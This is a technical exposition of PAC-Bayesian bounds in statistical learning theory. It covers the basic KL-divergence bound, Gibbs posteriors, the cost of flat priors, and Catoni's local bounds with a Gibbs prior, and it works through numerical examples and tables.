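# Local and relative PAC-Bayesian bounds

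## Randomised predictors, Gibbs distributions and the basic PAC-Bayesian bound

PAC-Bayesian bounds are upper limits on the error rate of a predictor that a learning method draws at random from a probability distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" means that the bound holds with a high probability set by the user. The method may choose the distribution, called the posterior, after seeing the data. The bound grows with the distance between the posterior and another distribution, the prior, which must not depend on the data. Local bounds reduce this distance by using a prior that already favours good predictors. Relative bounds limit the difference in error rate between a posterior and some reference. Both follow from one basic inequality.

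The subject goes back to *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) and *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* by McAllester (1998), who proved the first PAC-Bayesian bounds. The journal version, McAllester (1999), states them for an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary set of concepts. In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, Catoni (2007) rebuilt the theory with tools from statistical mechanics. The basic bound below is from that monograph.

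### Why the error rate on the sample is too low

A learner has N labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Each example consists of a pattern X, such as an image, and a label Y. The learner also has a family of predictors, indexed by a parameter θ, that guess Y from X. The risk R(θ), which cannot be observed, is the probability that predictor θ errs on a new example. The empirical risk r(θ) is the fraction of the N examples that θ gets wrong.

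For a predictor fixed before the sample is drawn, the average of r(θ) over samples equals R(θ), and its typical error is about √(R(1 − R)/N). Neither property is guaranteed when the predictor is chosen using the same sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

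The same textbook gives a more extreme example, in which a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2,000 students, the sample holds 1,000 of them, and the family contains every possible assignment of "even" or "odd" to the ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. But its predictions are only guesses for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total, so its risk is at least 1/4.

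When the family has only M predictors, a crude repair works. Each predictor's empirical risk is misleading with small probability, and adding up the M probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every predictor satisfies

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √(log(M/ε) / 2N).

Choosing among M candidates adds a log M term inside the square root. The learner can also divide the tolerance ε unevenly, giving each predictor θ a share π(θ) fixed before seeing the sample. Then log M becomes log(1/π(θ)), which is small for favoured predictors and large for the rest. Neither version works for a continuous family, such as all linear classifiers, where M is infinite and a spread-out π gives each single predictor a share of zero. PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid this problem by letting the learner return a distribution over predictors.

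### Priors, posteriors and Gibbs distributions

A randomised predictor applies a fresh θ, drawn from the posterior ρ, to each new pattern. Its error rate is ρ(R), the average of R under ρ, and its error rate on the sample is ρ(r). The prior π is any distribution over predictors that does not depend on the sample. The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes, the rules of Bayesian inference need not connect them. The prior also need not express a true belief. The bound remains valid if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

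Suppose there are four predictors, A, B, C and D, with empirical risks 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.50 on a sample of 1,000, and the prior gives each a probability of 1/4. A posterior that puts all its mass on A is the usual choice of the predictor with the lowest empirical risk. A posterior can also split its mass equally between A and B, or keep 1/4 on each predictor.

The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved:

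K(ρ, π) = average under ρ of log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)).

The divergence of ρ from π is zero when ρ = π and positive otherwise. It is infinite if ρ puts mass where π puts none. With a uniform prior, the divergence is log 4 ≈ 1.39 if the posterior puts all its mass on A, but log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it splits the mass evenly between A and B. The divergence is therefore smaller when the learner does not choose between two nearly equal predictors. With a prior that puts 0.7 on A and 0.1 on each of the others, the divergence for a posterior entirely on A falls to log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36. Concentrating the posterior raises the divergence from a fixed prior, and only a prior that puts more mass on the same predictors lowers it again.

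Seldin describes K(ρ, π) as the amount of selection the learner has made. The PAC-Bayesian bound grows with this amount, whereas older bounds grow with the size of the whole family of predictors.

A Gibbs distribution reweights the prior by an exponential of the error rate. The Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature λ, which Catoni writes π_exp(−λr), gives predictor θ the mass

π(θ) exp(−λ r(θ)) / Z, with Z = π[exp(−λr)],

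where π[·] denotes the average under the prior and Z makes the masses add up to one. Physicists use the same formula for a system of particles, with energy in the place of error. At λ = 0 the distribution is the prior, and as λ grows the mass collects on the predictors with the fewest errors. For the four predictors (rounded):

| λ | A | B | C | D | ρ(r) | K(ρ, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0 |
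| 10 | 0.447 | 0.366 | 0.164 | 0.022 | 0.230 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 1.02 |
| 234 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 1.33 |

Rows with lower error on the sample have higher divergence. Replacing r with the unknown R in the same formula gives a Gibbs prior. This prior does not depend on the sample, so it is valid under the theory, although nobody can compute it. Local bounds start from this prior.

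### Deriving the bound

Catoni's derivation begins with one predictor θ, fixed in advance. Its number of errors on the sample is a sum of N independent indicators, each equal to 1 with probability R(θ). The average of an exponential of such a sum is a product of N equal factors. With a = λ/N, and E for the average over samples,

E[exp(−λ r(θ))] = [1 − R(θ)(1 − e^(−a))]^N.

Define the function Φ(p) = −(1/a) log[1 − p(1 − e^(−a))]. The right-hand side is then exp(−λ Φ(R(θ))), and moving it to the left gives

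E[exp{λ[Φ(R(θ)) − r(θ)]}] = 1.

(If the examples are independent but come from different distributions, R is the average over those distributions and "= 1" becomes "≤ 1".) For small a, Φ(p) is close to p − (a/2) p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single error. An earlier version of Catoni's work used an approximation here, but keeping the exact formula turned out to be both simpler and tighter.

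This already gives a bound for a single predictor. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative variable with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε. So, with probability at least 1 − ε,

R(θ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(r(θ) + log(1/ε)/λ), where Φ⁻¹(q) = (1 − e^(−aq)) / (1 − e^(−a)).

Catoni uses one numerical example throughout the monograph, with N = 1000, r(θ) = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. For these values, the bound gives R(θ) ≤ 0.2402 at λ = 234, while the square-root formula above, with M = 1, gives 0.248. For one fixed predictor, the learner may use the best λ without loosening the bound, because that λ depends on R(θ), which is unknown but not random.

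The next step is to average over the prior π. Let U(θ) = λ[Φ(R(θ)) − r(θ)]. For each θ, exp(U(θ)) has mean at most 1 over samples, so its average over π does too: E[π[exp(U)]] ≤ 1. This step requires a prior that does not depend on the sample, since otherwise we could not swap the two averages.

So far nothing concerns the posterior. The link is an identity about distributions that holds for any bounded function h of θ:

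log π[exp(h)] = sup over ρ of { ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) }.

This follows from the definition of K(ρ, π_exp(h)), the divergence of ρ from the prior reweighted by exp(h), which equals K(ρ, π) − ρ(h) + log π[exp(h)]. A divergence is never negative, so ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) is at most log π[exp(h)], with equality exactly when ρ is the reweighted prior. For the four predictors with h = −10r, log π[exp(h)] is −2.58. The value of ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) is −3.05 when ρ is the prior, −2 − 1.39 = −3.39 when ρ puts all the mass on A, and −2.30 − 0.28 = −2.58 when ρ is the Gibbs posterior at λ = 10.

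Taking h = U turns the averaged inequality into

E[exp{ sup over ρ of ( ρ(U) − K(ρ, π) ) }] ≤ 1.

The supremum is now inside the average over samples, so it covers any posterior the learner picks after looking at the data. In the union argument for M predictors we had to add up M probabilities of failure, but here we need to control only one random quantity, however large the family is.

Markov's inequality finishes the proof. With probability at least 1 − ε, every ρ satisfies ρ(U) − K(ρ, π) ≤ log(1/ε). Because Φ is convex, Φ(ρ(R)) is at most the average of Φ(R) under ρ, so the inequality also holds with Φ(ρ(R)) in its place. Solving for ρ(R) gives Catoni's Theorem 1.2.6. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, all posteriors ρ satisfy

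ρ(R) ≤ Φ⁻¹( ρ(r) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)] / λ ).

Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x, a linear form follows:

ρ(R) ≤ a/(1 − e^(−a)) × ( ρ(r) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)] / λ ).

The factor in front is at least 1 and stays close to it while λ is well below N. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, runs the same argument with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded variables, and reaches a version that is easier to read:

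ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λ/(8N) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)] / λ.

It shows the part λ plays. A large λ makes the divergence cheap and the λ/(8N) term expensive.

### The Gibbs posterior minimises the bound

At fixed λ, only ρ(r) + K(ρ, π)/λ depends on the posterior. The identity from the derivation, with h = −λr, rewrites this quantity as

K(ρ, π_exp(−λr))/λ − (log Z)/λ.

The second term does not involve ρ, and the first is zero for the Gibbs posterior and positive for every other choice. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) state as a lemma that the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser and that the bound at the minimum is Φ⁻¹([−log Z + log(1/ε)]/λ). Because Z is an average over the prior, one can evaluate the best bound without sampling from the posterior. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues use the difference of two such log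 Z values to judge whether extra features, available only during training, are worth having.

For the four predictors, with λ = 234 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 0.246. It would be 0.2402 for a single predictor fixed beforehand with the same error rate, so choosing among four candidates adds about 0.006. The linear form gives 0.253 and Alquier's version 0.255.

One way to get a single predictor is to draw it once from the posterior and use it for all new patterns. Catoni's Theorem 1.2.7 covers this case. The bound has the same form as the one for the average risk, except that r(θ), for the θ drawn, replaces ρ(r), and the logarithm of the posterior's density with respect to the prior, evaluated at that θ, replaces K(ρ, π). The probability 1 − ε is then over both the sample and the draw. For a Gibbs posterior, the right-hand side is exactly the same as for the average risk.

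The other approach starts from an ordinary estimator and randomises it. In a continuous family, putting all the mass on one θ makes the divergence K infinite, so some spread is necessary. Catoni spreads the mass over all predictors that label the sample patterns exactly as the estimator does. This leaves the error rate on the sample unchanged, and K becomes −log of the prior mass of that set. In typical problems, the randomised predictor should give most new patterns the same label as the original estimator, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

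The theorem requires λ in advance, while the best value depends on ρ(r) and K(ρ, π), which the learner only knows afterwards. It is roughly

λ = √( 2N [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)] / (ρ(r)(1 − ρ(r))) ).

Catoni's remedy is to let λ range over a grid of powers αᵏ of some α > 1, give the k-th value the share 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the tolerance ε, and take the best bound on the grid. This adds log((k + 1)(k + 2)) to the divergence, a term that grows only like log log λ. For N = 1000, ρ(r) = 0.2, K(ρ, π) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.286 with powers of two, compared with 0.274 if the learner had guessed the good value λ = 427 beforehand. A finer grid reduces the loss from gaps between values but increases the added term. Seldin treats an inequality due to Seeger that has no λ. It bounds the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with parameters ρ(r) and ρ(R) by [K(ρ, π) + log(2√N/ε)]/N. For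 the same numbers it gives a bound of 0.284 on ρ(R), so the choice between the two methods hardly matters here.

### Deviation bounds and bounds on the average

Theorem 1.2.6 is a deviation bound: it holds with probability at least 1 − ε over the sample the learner actually has. A bound on the average controls E[ρ(R)], the risk averaged over all samples the learner might have had. It comes from the same exponential inequality, with Jensen's inequality in place of Markov's, and log(1/ε) disappears:

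E[ρ(R)] ≤ Φ⁻¹( E[ρ(r)] + E[K(ρ, π)]/λ ).

The averages on the right are fixed numbers, so λ can be tuned to them without a grid. Substituting the approximately optimal λ gives Catoni's Theorem 1.2.2. With N = 1000, an average empirical risk of 0.2 and an average divergence of 10, the theorem bounds the average risk by slightly less than 0.2604. A more classical formula in the style of Vapnik, whose theory measures the richness of the whole family, gives slightly more than 0.2622. The deviation bound at the same error rate and divergence is larger, at 0.274, because it gives 99% confidence about one particular sample.

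Catoni warns against relying on the bound on the average, even though it is smaller. The learner sees one value of ρ(r) and one of K(ρ, π), never their averages. Plugging the observed values into the linear form gives a quantity whose average is at least E[ρ(R)], but on a given sample it can easily fall below ρ(R), because a random quantity can have a larger average than another and still be smaller most of the time. Choosing between estimators with a guarantee therefore requires deviation bounds. Bounds on the average indicate how far the constants might shrink and are useful for studying how quickly a method improves with more data.

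For that last purpose, the right-hand side should not contain the sample. Alquier calls a bound empirical if it can be computed from the data, and an oracle bound if it compares the risk with the lowest achievable risk. An empirical bound may show that the error rate is at most 0.12 without showing whether more data would help. In the simplest oracle bound, with a uniform prior and a suitable λ, the average risk of the Gibbs posterior over M predictors exceeds the lowest risk among them by at most √(log M / (2N)), which is 0.026 for four predictors and N = 1000.

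How fast such bounds tighten depends on the error rate. Minimising Alquier's version over λ leaves a gap of √([K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)] / 2N) between ρ(R) and ρ(r). This is the slow rate, 1/√N, at which halving the gap takes four times the data. A faster rate is possible when errors are rare, because the variance of a single error, p(1 − p), vanishes with the error probability p. For a posterior that makes no mistakes on the sample, Catoni's bound becomes ρ(R) ≤ 1 − exp(−[K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/N), or roughly [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/N, and halving it takes only twice the data. With K(ρ, π) = 10, N = 1000 and ε = 0.01, the fast formula gives 0.0145 and the slow one 0.085. When even the best predictor in the family makes errors, ρ(R) cannot fall to zero, but the excess risk, its distance from the lowest risk in the family, can still shrink faster than 1/√N. Proving this requires studying differences in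 error between predictors, because two good predictors tend to fail on the same examples, and the noise they share cancels.

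## What a prior spread over the whole model costs

Most learning methods return one predictor. To apply the basic bound to such a method, we choose a posterior concentrated near that predictor. A flat prior, spread over the whole model, puts very little mass near the predictor, so the divergence K(ρ, π) is large. Most of this divergence would disappear if the prior already favoured the region around the predictor.

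### Posteriors near a single estimator

Catoni randomises an estimator θ̂ over the set Δ of predictors that agree with it on every sample pattern. The resulting posterior has divergence −log π(Δ) from the prior π, which is the smallest possible for a posterior confined to Δ.

Suppose each pattern is a number between 0 and 1, and predictor θ outputs "yes" when the number exceeds θ. Two thresholds label the sample identically if no pattern lies between them, so Δ is the gap between two neighbouring patterns. With a uniform prior and 1,000 evenly spread patterns, the gap has length 1/1000 and the complexity term is log 1000 ≈ 6.9. If the patterns instead form two clusters 0.1 apart and θ̂ lies between them, the complexity term is log 10 ≈ 2.3.

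Catoni compares the negative log of Δ's prior mass with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension h, the size of the largest set of patterns that the family can label in every possible way. The sample divides the family into at most (eN/h)^h sets like Δ. Their prior masses sum to one, so at least one set has a negative log mass of at most h log(eN/h), which is 56 for h = 10 and N = 1000. The value for the estimator's set may be higher. Catoni expects it to stay below this figure when the model and prior suit the task, meaning that the prior leaves more room between the classes found by the estimator than between other divisions of the patterns.

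Alquier (2008), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers*, restricts the Gibbs posterior to the predictors with the lowest empirical risk that together hold a share q of its mass, and draws one of them. This ensures that the drawn predictor has an empirical risk near the minimum. The restriction raises λρ(r) + K(ρ, π) by log(1/q), or 2.3 when q = 0.1, which follows from the identity that shows the Gibbs posterior minimizes this sum. The empirical risk term λρ(r) falls, but the divergence from the prior rises by more. Alquier notes that q = 1 gives the best bound, and that smaller values are for practitioners uneasy about drawing a predictor from the whole space.

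### From the randomised predictor back to the estimator

These bounds apply to a predictor drawn from near θ̂, and a user may want a guarantee for θ̂ itself. Catoni gives two ways to get one. Let D(θ, θ′) be the probability that two predictors disagree on a new pattern. Their risks cannot differ by more than this, so

R(θ̂) ≤ ρ(R) + ρ[D(·, θ̂)].

In the first threshold example, the last term is at most 0.001 if new patterns are also evenly spread. Computing this term requires the distribution of the patterns, which is usually unknown.

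The other way works when R is convex in the parameter on Δ. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor at the average parameter of ρ then has risk at most ρ(R). The guarantee applies to this average parameter instead of θ̂. Catoni considers the convexity assumption mild when θ̂ minimises the empirical risk, because Δ should then lie near a minimum of R.

Neural networks rarely satisfy such convexity conditions. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, do without them. Let w̄ be the average parameter of ρ, and let R and r now stand for the average of some loss on new data and on the sample. A PAC-Bayesian bound for ρ becomes a bound for w̄ if we replace ρ(r) by r(w̄) and add the term

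Ω = [R(w̄) − ρ(R)] − [r(w̄) − ρ(r)].

Each bracket is a Jensen gap, the change in loss when the average parameter replaces a random one. A large gap does no harm if it is equally large on the sample and on new data. For Gaussian posteriors with a fixed standard deviation σ, Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that Ω is at most of order 1/√N if the loss and the predictors are smooth enough. The 0–1 error is not smooth, so for classification they use a smooth upper bound on it. The argument from convexity leaves the term ρ(r) − r(w̄) in the bound, and this term need not vanish with more data.

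A smaller σ makes the limit on Ω smaller, but it also increases the divergence. In their bound for linear predictors, the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero and the posterior is a Gaussian of the same width centred at w̄, so that

K(ρ, π) = ‖w̄‖²/(2σ²).

Halving σ multiplies the divergence by four. The prior narrows along with the posterior here, but around the wrong point.

The bounds are still far from useful for networks. For networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST handwritten digits, they equal 1 at the true sample size and so give no information. To compare growth with network width, Lemire Paquin and colleagues used a fictitious sample size of 10¹¹. Their bound grew roughly as the width to the power 0.27 or 0.38, depending on the learning rate, compared with 0.76 and 0.46 for an earlier margin-based bound by Biggs and Guedj. The test error fell slightly as the width increased.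 Some terms in the new bound were estimated from the training run, so the comparison shows only a trend.

### Narrowing the posterior raises the charge

Suppose a model has d = 10 parameters, each between 0 and 1, and the prior is uniform on this unit cube. After seeing N = 1000 examples, the learner uses a posterior that is uniform on a small cube around the estimator. A natural side length is 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032, since estimates from N examples typically fluctuate by about 1/√N. The density of the posterior with respect to the prior is the ratio of the two volumes, so

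K(ρ, π) = 10 × log √1000 = 10 × ½ log 1000 ≈ 34.5.

Suppose the prior is instead uniform on a cube that contains the posterior cube and has only twice its side length. The volumes differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the divergence is 10 log 2 ≈ 6.9. The table shows both divergences for several posterior widths. It also shows the bound on ρ(R) from Catoni's Theorem 1.2.6, assuming that ρ(r) = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and the learner has guessed the best λ in advance.

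| Side of posterior cube | K, prior on unit cube | Bound | K, prior on cube of twice the side | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.265 | 6.9 | 0.265 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 0.304 | 6.9 | 0.265 |
| 0.032 | 34.5 | 0.326 | 6.9 | 0.265 |
| 0.01 | 46.1 | 0.345 | 6.9 | 0.265 |

If the prior is fixed, narrowing the posterior increases its divergence from the prior, which loosens the bound. The divergence stays constant only if the prior also narrows around the same place.

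The learner cannot know where to place the second prior, because the prior must not depend on the sample and the estimator's location does. If the posterior cube extends even slightly outside the prior cube, the divergence is infinite.

Gaussian distributions behave similarly. In an example from Alquier's introduction, the prior has mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and the posterior has mean m and standard deviation σ/√N. The divergence is then at most ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log N. The second term is again 34.5 for d = 10 and N = 1000, and it remains even if the prior is centred exactly on the estimator, because the prior is still too wide.

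The learner cannot escape by keeping the posterior wide, since a wide posterior includes worse predictors. Alquier also treats a uniform prior on a ball of radius B, in a model where moving the parameter by a distance s changes the risk by at most Ls. A posterior on a ball of radius s around the best parameter then costs at most

Ls + (d/λ) log(B/s).

The minimum is (d/λ) log(eBLλ/d), attained at s = d/(λL). So even at the best width, the divergence grows with the logarithm of λ.

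### The best possible prior

How much of the divergence comes from a poorly placed prior has an exact answer, at least on average over samples. Let ρ̄ = E[ρ] be the average posterior, the distribution of the chosen parameter when both the sample and the draw from ρ are random. For every sample,

log(ρ/π) = log(ρ/ρ̄) + log(ρ̄/π).

Averaging under ρ, and then over samples, gives

E[K(ρ, π)] = E[K(ρ, ρ̄)] + K(ρ̄, π).

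The first term on the right is the mutual information between the sample and the chosen parameter, which measures how much information one gives about the other. It does not depend on the prior, and a separate literature builds bounds directly on it. The second term is the excess due to the choice of prior. It is zero when π = ρ̄ and positive otherwise, so the average posterior is the best prior for a given ρ.

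For the cubes, we can calculate both terms if we assume that the posterior is uniform on one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small cubes that make up the cube of twice the side, and that each small cube is equally likely. The average posterior is then uniform on the larger cube. The mutual information is log 1024 ≈ 6.9, because the sample determines only which of the 1,024 cubes the learner uses. The other term, the divergence of the average posterior from the flat prior on the unit cube, is 34.5 − 6.9 = 27.6. With a flat prior, the average divergence of the posterior from the prior is therefore five times as large as it needs to be.

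Even with the best prior, the posterior still has to be spread out. If the learner puts all the posterior mass on an estimator that varies continuously with the sample, the mutual information is infinite. A posterior that ignores the sample has zero mutual information, but its predictors are no better than draws from a fixed distribution.

The average posterior can serve as a prior under the theory because it does not depend on the particular sample. But it cannot be computed, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. When the posterior is a Gibbs distribution built on a flat prior, the average posterior should, in favourable cases, concentrate near the minima of R. Local bounds use a Gibbs prior built from R as a workable substitute.

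### The dimension of a model and the cost of a flat prior

The example with cubes relied on a particular shape. For general models, Catoni measures how scarce good predictors are under the prior by a number d, called the dimension. Writing R_min for the lowest risk in the model (ignoring sets of predictors with zero prior mass), he defines

d = sup over β > 0 of β [π_exp(−βR)(R) − R_min].

d is the smallest number such that, at every inverse temperature β, the Gibbs prior has an average excess risk of at most d/β.

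The name fits if the prior mass of predictors with excess risk below t is proportional to t^D, up to some maximum excess risk. The average excess risk of the Gibbs prior is then close to D/β for large β, and d = D. D is the number of parameters if the excess risk grows in proportion to the distance from the best parameter, and half that number if it grows as the square of the distance, as it does near a smooth minimum. Alquier (2008) remarks that, in many cases, assuming a finite d amounts to assuming a finite number of parameters, proportional to d.

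When d is infinite, Catoni replaces R_min in the definition with R_min + η for a small margin η > 0. The resulting dimension is at most −log π(R ≤ R_min + η), so it is always finite, but the bound includes η as additional risk.

The empirical dimension d_e uses r in place of R:

d_e = sup over β > 0 of β [π_exp(−βr)(r) − r_min] ≤ −log π(r = r_min).

It needs no margin because r takes only finitely many values, so a positive share of the prior attains the minimum. For the four predictors in the earlier example, d_e is about 0.31, reached near β = 15, and its upper limit is log 4, or about 1.39.

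The cost of a flat prior now follows from a short integral. Consider

f(λ) = −log π[exp(−λ(R − R_min))].

By the identity used to derive the basic bound, f(λ) is the smallest possible value of λ × (average excess risk of ρ) + K(ρ, π). It therefore includes both the divergence and the loss from spreading the posterior. At λ = 0 it is zero. Its derivative at β is the average excess risk of the Gibbs prior at inverse temperature β, so

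f(λ) = ∫ from 0 to λ of [π_exp(−βR)(R) − R_min] dβ.

The excess risk in the integral is at most d/β by the definition of d. It is also at most 1, because R is a probability. Using the limit of 1 up to β = d and the limit of d/β from there to λ gives, for λ ≥ d,

f(λ) ≤ d + d log(λ/d) = d log(eλ/d).

This is the complexity term for a flat prior. It has the same form as the result for the ball, and at λ = N it matches the Vapnik–Chervonenkis formula with d in place of h. For d = 10 and λ = 1000, it is 56.

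Catoni's Corollary 1.2.5 puts this charge into the bound on the average. For the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature λ,

E[ρ(R)] ≤ Φ⁻¹(R_min + (d/λ) log(eλ/d)).

With N = 1000, d = 10 and R_min = 0.2, the best λ is near 650 and the right-hand side is 0.348. A deviation bound of the same form uses r_min and d_e, which the learner can compute, and adds log(1/ε)/λ inside the brackets. For small finite families, the formula can give a larger value than the logarithm of the number of predictors. With the four predictors and λ = 234, it gives an empirical charge of 2.3, whereas log 4 is 1.39.

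Localisation should remove the logarithm, which comes from integrating over inverse temperatures from zero, where the Gibbs prior equals the flat prior, up to λ. For d = 10, the part of the integral from λ/2 to λ is at most 10 log 2 ≈ 6.9, however large λ is. The upper bound on the rest, from zero to λ/2, grows with λ. That part of the integral accounts for moving the mass from the whole model to the region of good predictors.

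The logarithm also makes the method improve more slowly with more data. For regression with squared loss and a bounded d-dimensional model, Alquier (2008) reports that estimators chosen by minimising a flat-prior bound reach an excess risk of order (d log N)/N, where N is the number of examples, while the best possible order is d/N. The factor log N is 6.9 at N = 1,000 and 13.8 at N = 1,000,000.

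### The union-bound objection

A learner might hope to avoid the logarithm with a cleverer fixed prior. Catoni describes one that is concentrated on a list of special predictors. For each k, it chooses a finite set of predictors such that every predictor in the model disagrees with some member of the set on at most a fraction 2^(−k) of new patterns. It then divides the mass 1/(k(k + 1)) equally among the members. Using the k-th set costs at most

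2^(−k) + [log(size of the set) + log(k(k + 1))]/λ

above the lowest risk. In a typical model with d parameters, however, the size of the set grows roughly as 2^(kd), so its logarithm is about kd log 2. With d = 10 and k = 5 this is 34.7, almost the same as for the cubes. Constructing the sets also requires the distribution of the patterns.

Another of Catoni's priors covers the whole real line by putting its mass on numbers with a finite binary expansion, with less mass on those with longer expansions. For a parameter between 1/2 and 1, specified to the nearest 1/32, the complexity term is at most about 9.1, or 91 for ten such parameters. A uniform prior on a grid of the same spacing in the ten-dimensional unit cube gives a smaller term, 10 log 32 ≈ 34.7, but the learner must know that the parameters lie in that cube.

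Both priors put positive mass on individual predictors, so the posterior can be a single predictor θ. The complexity term is then log(1/π(θ)), which is finite, and a union bound that splits ε unequally among the predictors gives essentially the same guarantee. Catoni reports that some critics concluded from this that PAC-Bayesian theory adds nothing essential to union bounds. Alquier also introduces PAC-Bayesian bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to infinite families.

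For flat priors, the objection is largely fair. In the example with cubes, cutting the unit cube into cells of side 1/√1000 and applying a union bound to one predictor per cell would give the same complexity term, 34.5. With randomisation, the learner does not have to construct the grid, but the complexity term is no smaller. Catoni replies that general priors and posteriors are worth having anyway, and that union bounds alone would hardly be enough to prove the local and relative results. In a local bound, the weights on the predictors depend on the unknown risk, so the complexity term is also unknown and the learner has to bound it from the same sample.

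## Local bounds with a Gibbs prior built from the unknown risk

Catoni replaces the average posterior, which the learner cannot compute, with the Gibbs prior π_exp(−βR). This is a flat prior π reweighted by exp(−βR), so it puts more weight on predictors with a low true risk R.

### Why this prior is allowed

The Gibbs prior depends on the data distribution but not on the sample, so the proof of the basic bound still applies. But as Alquier points out, the learner cannot evaluate a bound containing this prior. A local bound therefore needs a second step that replaces the unknown divergence with one the learner can compute.

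A finite family shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that π is uniform over M predictors and that the posterior puts all its mass on the best one, θ*. Its divergence from π is log M, while its divergence from the Gibbs prior is

log Σ exp(−β[R(θ) − R(θ*)]),

where the sum runs over all M predictors. Alquier uses this formula to show that only predictors with nearly the lowest risk contribute much. Take a million predictors, of which ten share the lowest risk and the rest have a risk 0.1 higher. The divergence from the uniform prior is 13.8. From the Gibbs prior it is 8.8 at β = 50 and 2.3 at β = 200, which is almost exactly log 10. At β = 200, the 999,990 worse predictors have nearly dropped out of the calculation.

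The learner's posterior is usually a Gibbs posterior at some inverse temperature λ. Catoni gives the Gibbs prior a smaller inverse temperature β because the prior is meant to approximate the average posterior. Posteriors from different samples concentrate around slightly different places, so their average is more spread out than any one of them, and a Gibbs distribution spreads out as its inverse temperature falls. This argument is heuristic, but the bounds hold even if the approximation is poor.

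### Replacing the unknown divergence

From the definition of the KL divergence, the divergences of a posterior ρ from the Gibbs prior and from the Gibbs posterior at the same β are

K(ρ, π_exp(−βR)) = K(ρ, π) + βρ(R) + log π[exp(−βR)],

K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) = K(ρ, π) + βρ(r) + log π[exp(−βr)].

The learner can compute everything in the second line. Subtracting it from the first gives

K(ρ, π_exp(−βR)) = K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + β[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] + log π[exp(−βR)] − log π[exp(−βr)].

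The last two terms are logarithms of normalising constants, which physicists call log-partition functions. Their difference is unknown, but its average over samples is never positive. This is because log π[exp(−βr)] is a convex function of r, and the average of r over samples is R. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so

E[log π[exp(−βr)]] ≥ log π[exp(−βR)].

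For example, suppose that two predictors both have risk 0.30, but by chance one has an empirical risk of 0.28 and the other 0.32. With a uniform prior and β = 50, the log-partition function is −15 for the true risks and −14.57 for the empirical ones, regardless of which predictor has the lower empirical risk. The exponential gives more weight to the predictor with the lower empirical risk, so noise raises the log-partition function.

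Dropping the difference leaves

E[K(ρ, π_exp(−βR))] ≤ E[K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))] + β E[ρ(R) − ρ(r)].

The right-hand side still contains the unknown risk, multiplied by β. The basic bound on the average, applied with the Gibbs prior, has the risk on its left-hand side, multiplied by roughly λ:

λΦ(E[ρ(R)]) ≤ E[λρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βR))].

Here Φ is the function from the basic bound, with a = λ/N. Inserting the previous inequality and moving the risk to the left gives

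λΦ(E[ρ(R)]) − β E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[(λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))].

Since Φ is convex and Φ(0) = 0, λΦ(p) is at least N(1 − e^(−λ/N)) p. Dividing by the resulting coefficient gives the linear form of Catoni's Theorem 1.3.1. For any posterior ρ and any β with 0 ≤ β < N(1 − e^(−λ/N)),

E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[(λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))] / [N(1 − e^(−λ/N)) − β].

With λ = 2β and β < N/2, a simpler version follows:

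E[ρ(R)] ≤ 1/(1 − 2β/N) × E[ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))/β].

The divergence is now from a distribution that depends on the sample. Substituting such a distribution for the prior would invalidate the proof of the basic bound. The substitution is valid here because the derivation started from a prior that does not depend on the sample, and the larger factor in front compensates for the change.

The same calculation also gives a lower bound. Since the divergence from the Gibbs prior cannot be negative,

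E[ρ(R)] ≥ E[ρ(r) − K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))/β].

When ρ is itself the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β, the divergence is zero in both bounds. This is Catoni's Corollary 1.3.2:

E[ρ(r)] ≤ E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r)] / (1 − 2β/N).

So on average, a Gibbs posterior's error rate on its own sample is too low, but by a bounded factor that does not depend on the size of the model. With N = 1000, β = 100 and an average empirical risk of 0.3, the average risk lies between 0.3 and 0.375. With N = 100,000, β = 1000 and an average empirical risk of 0.21, it lies between 0.21 and 0.2143.

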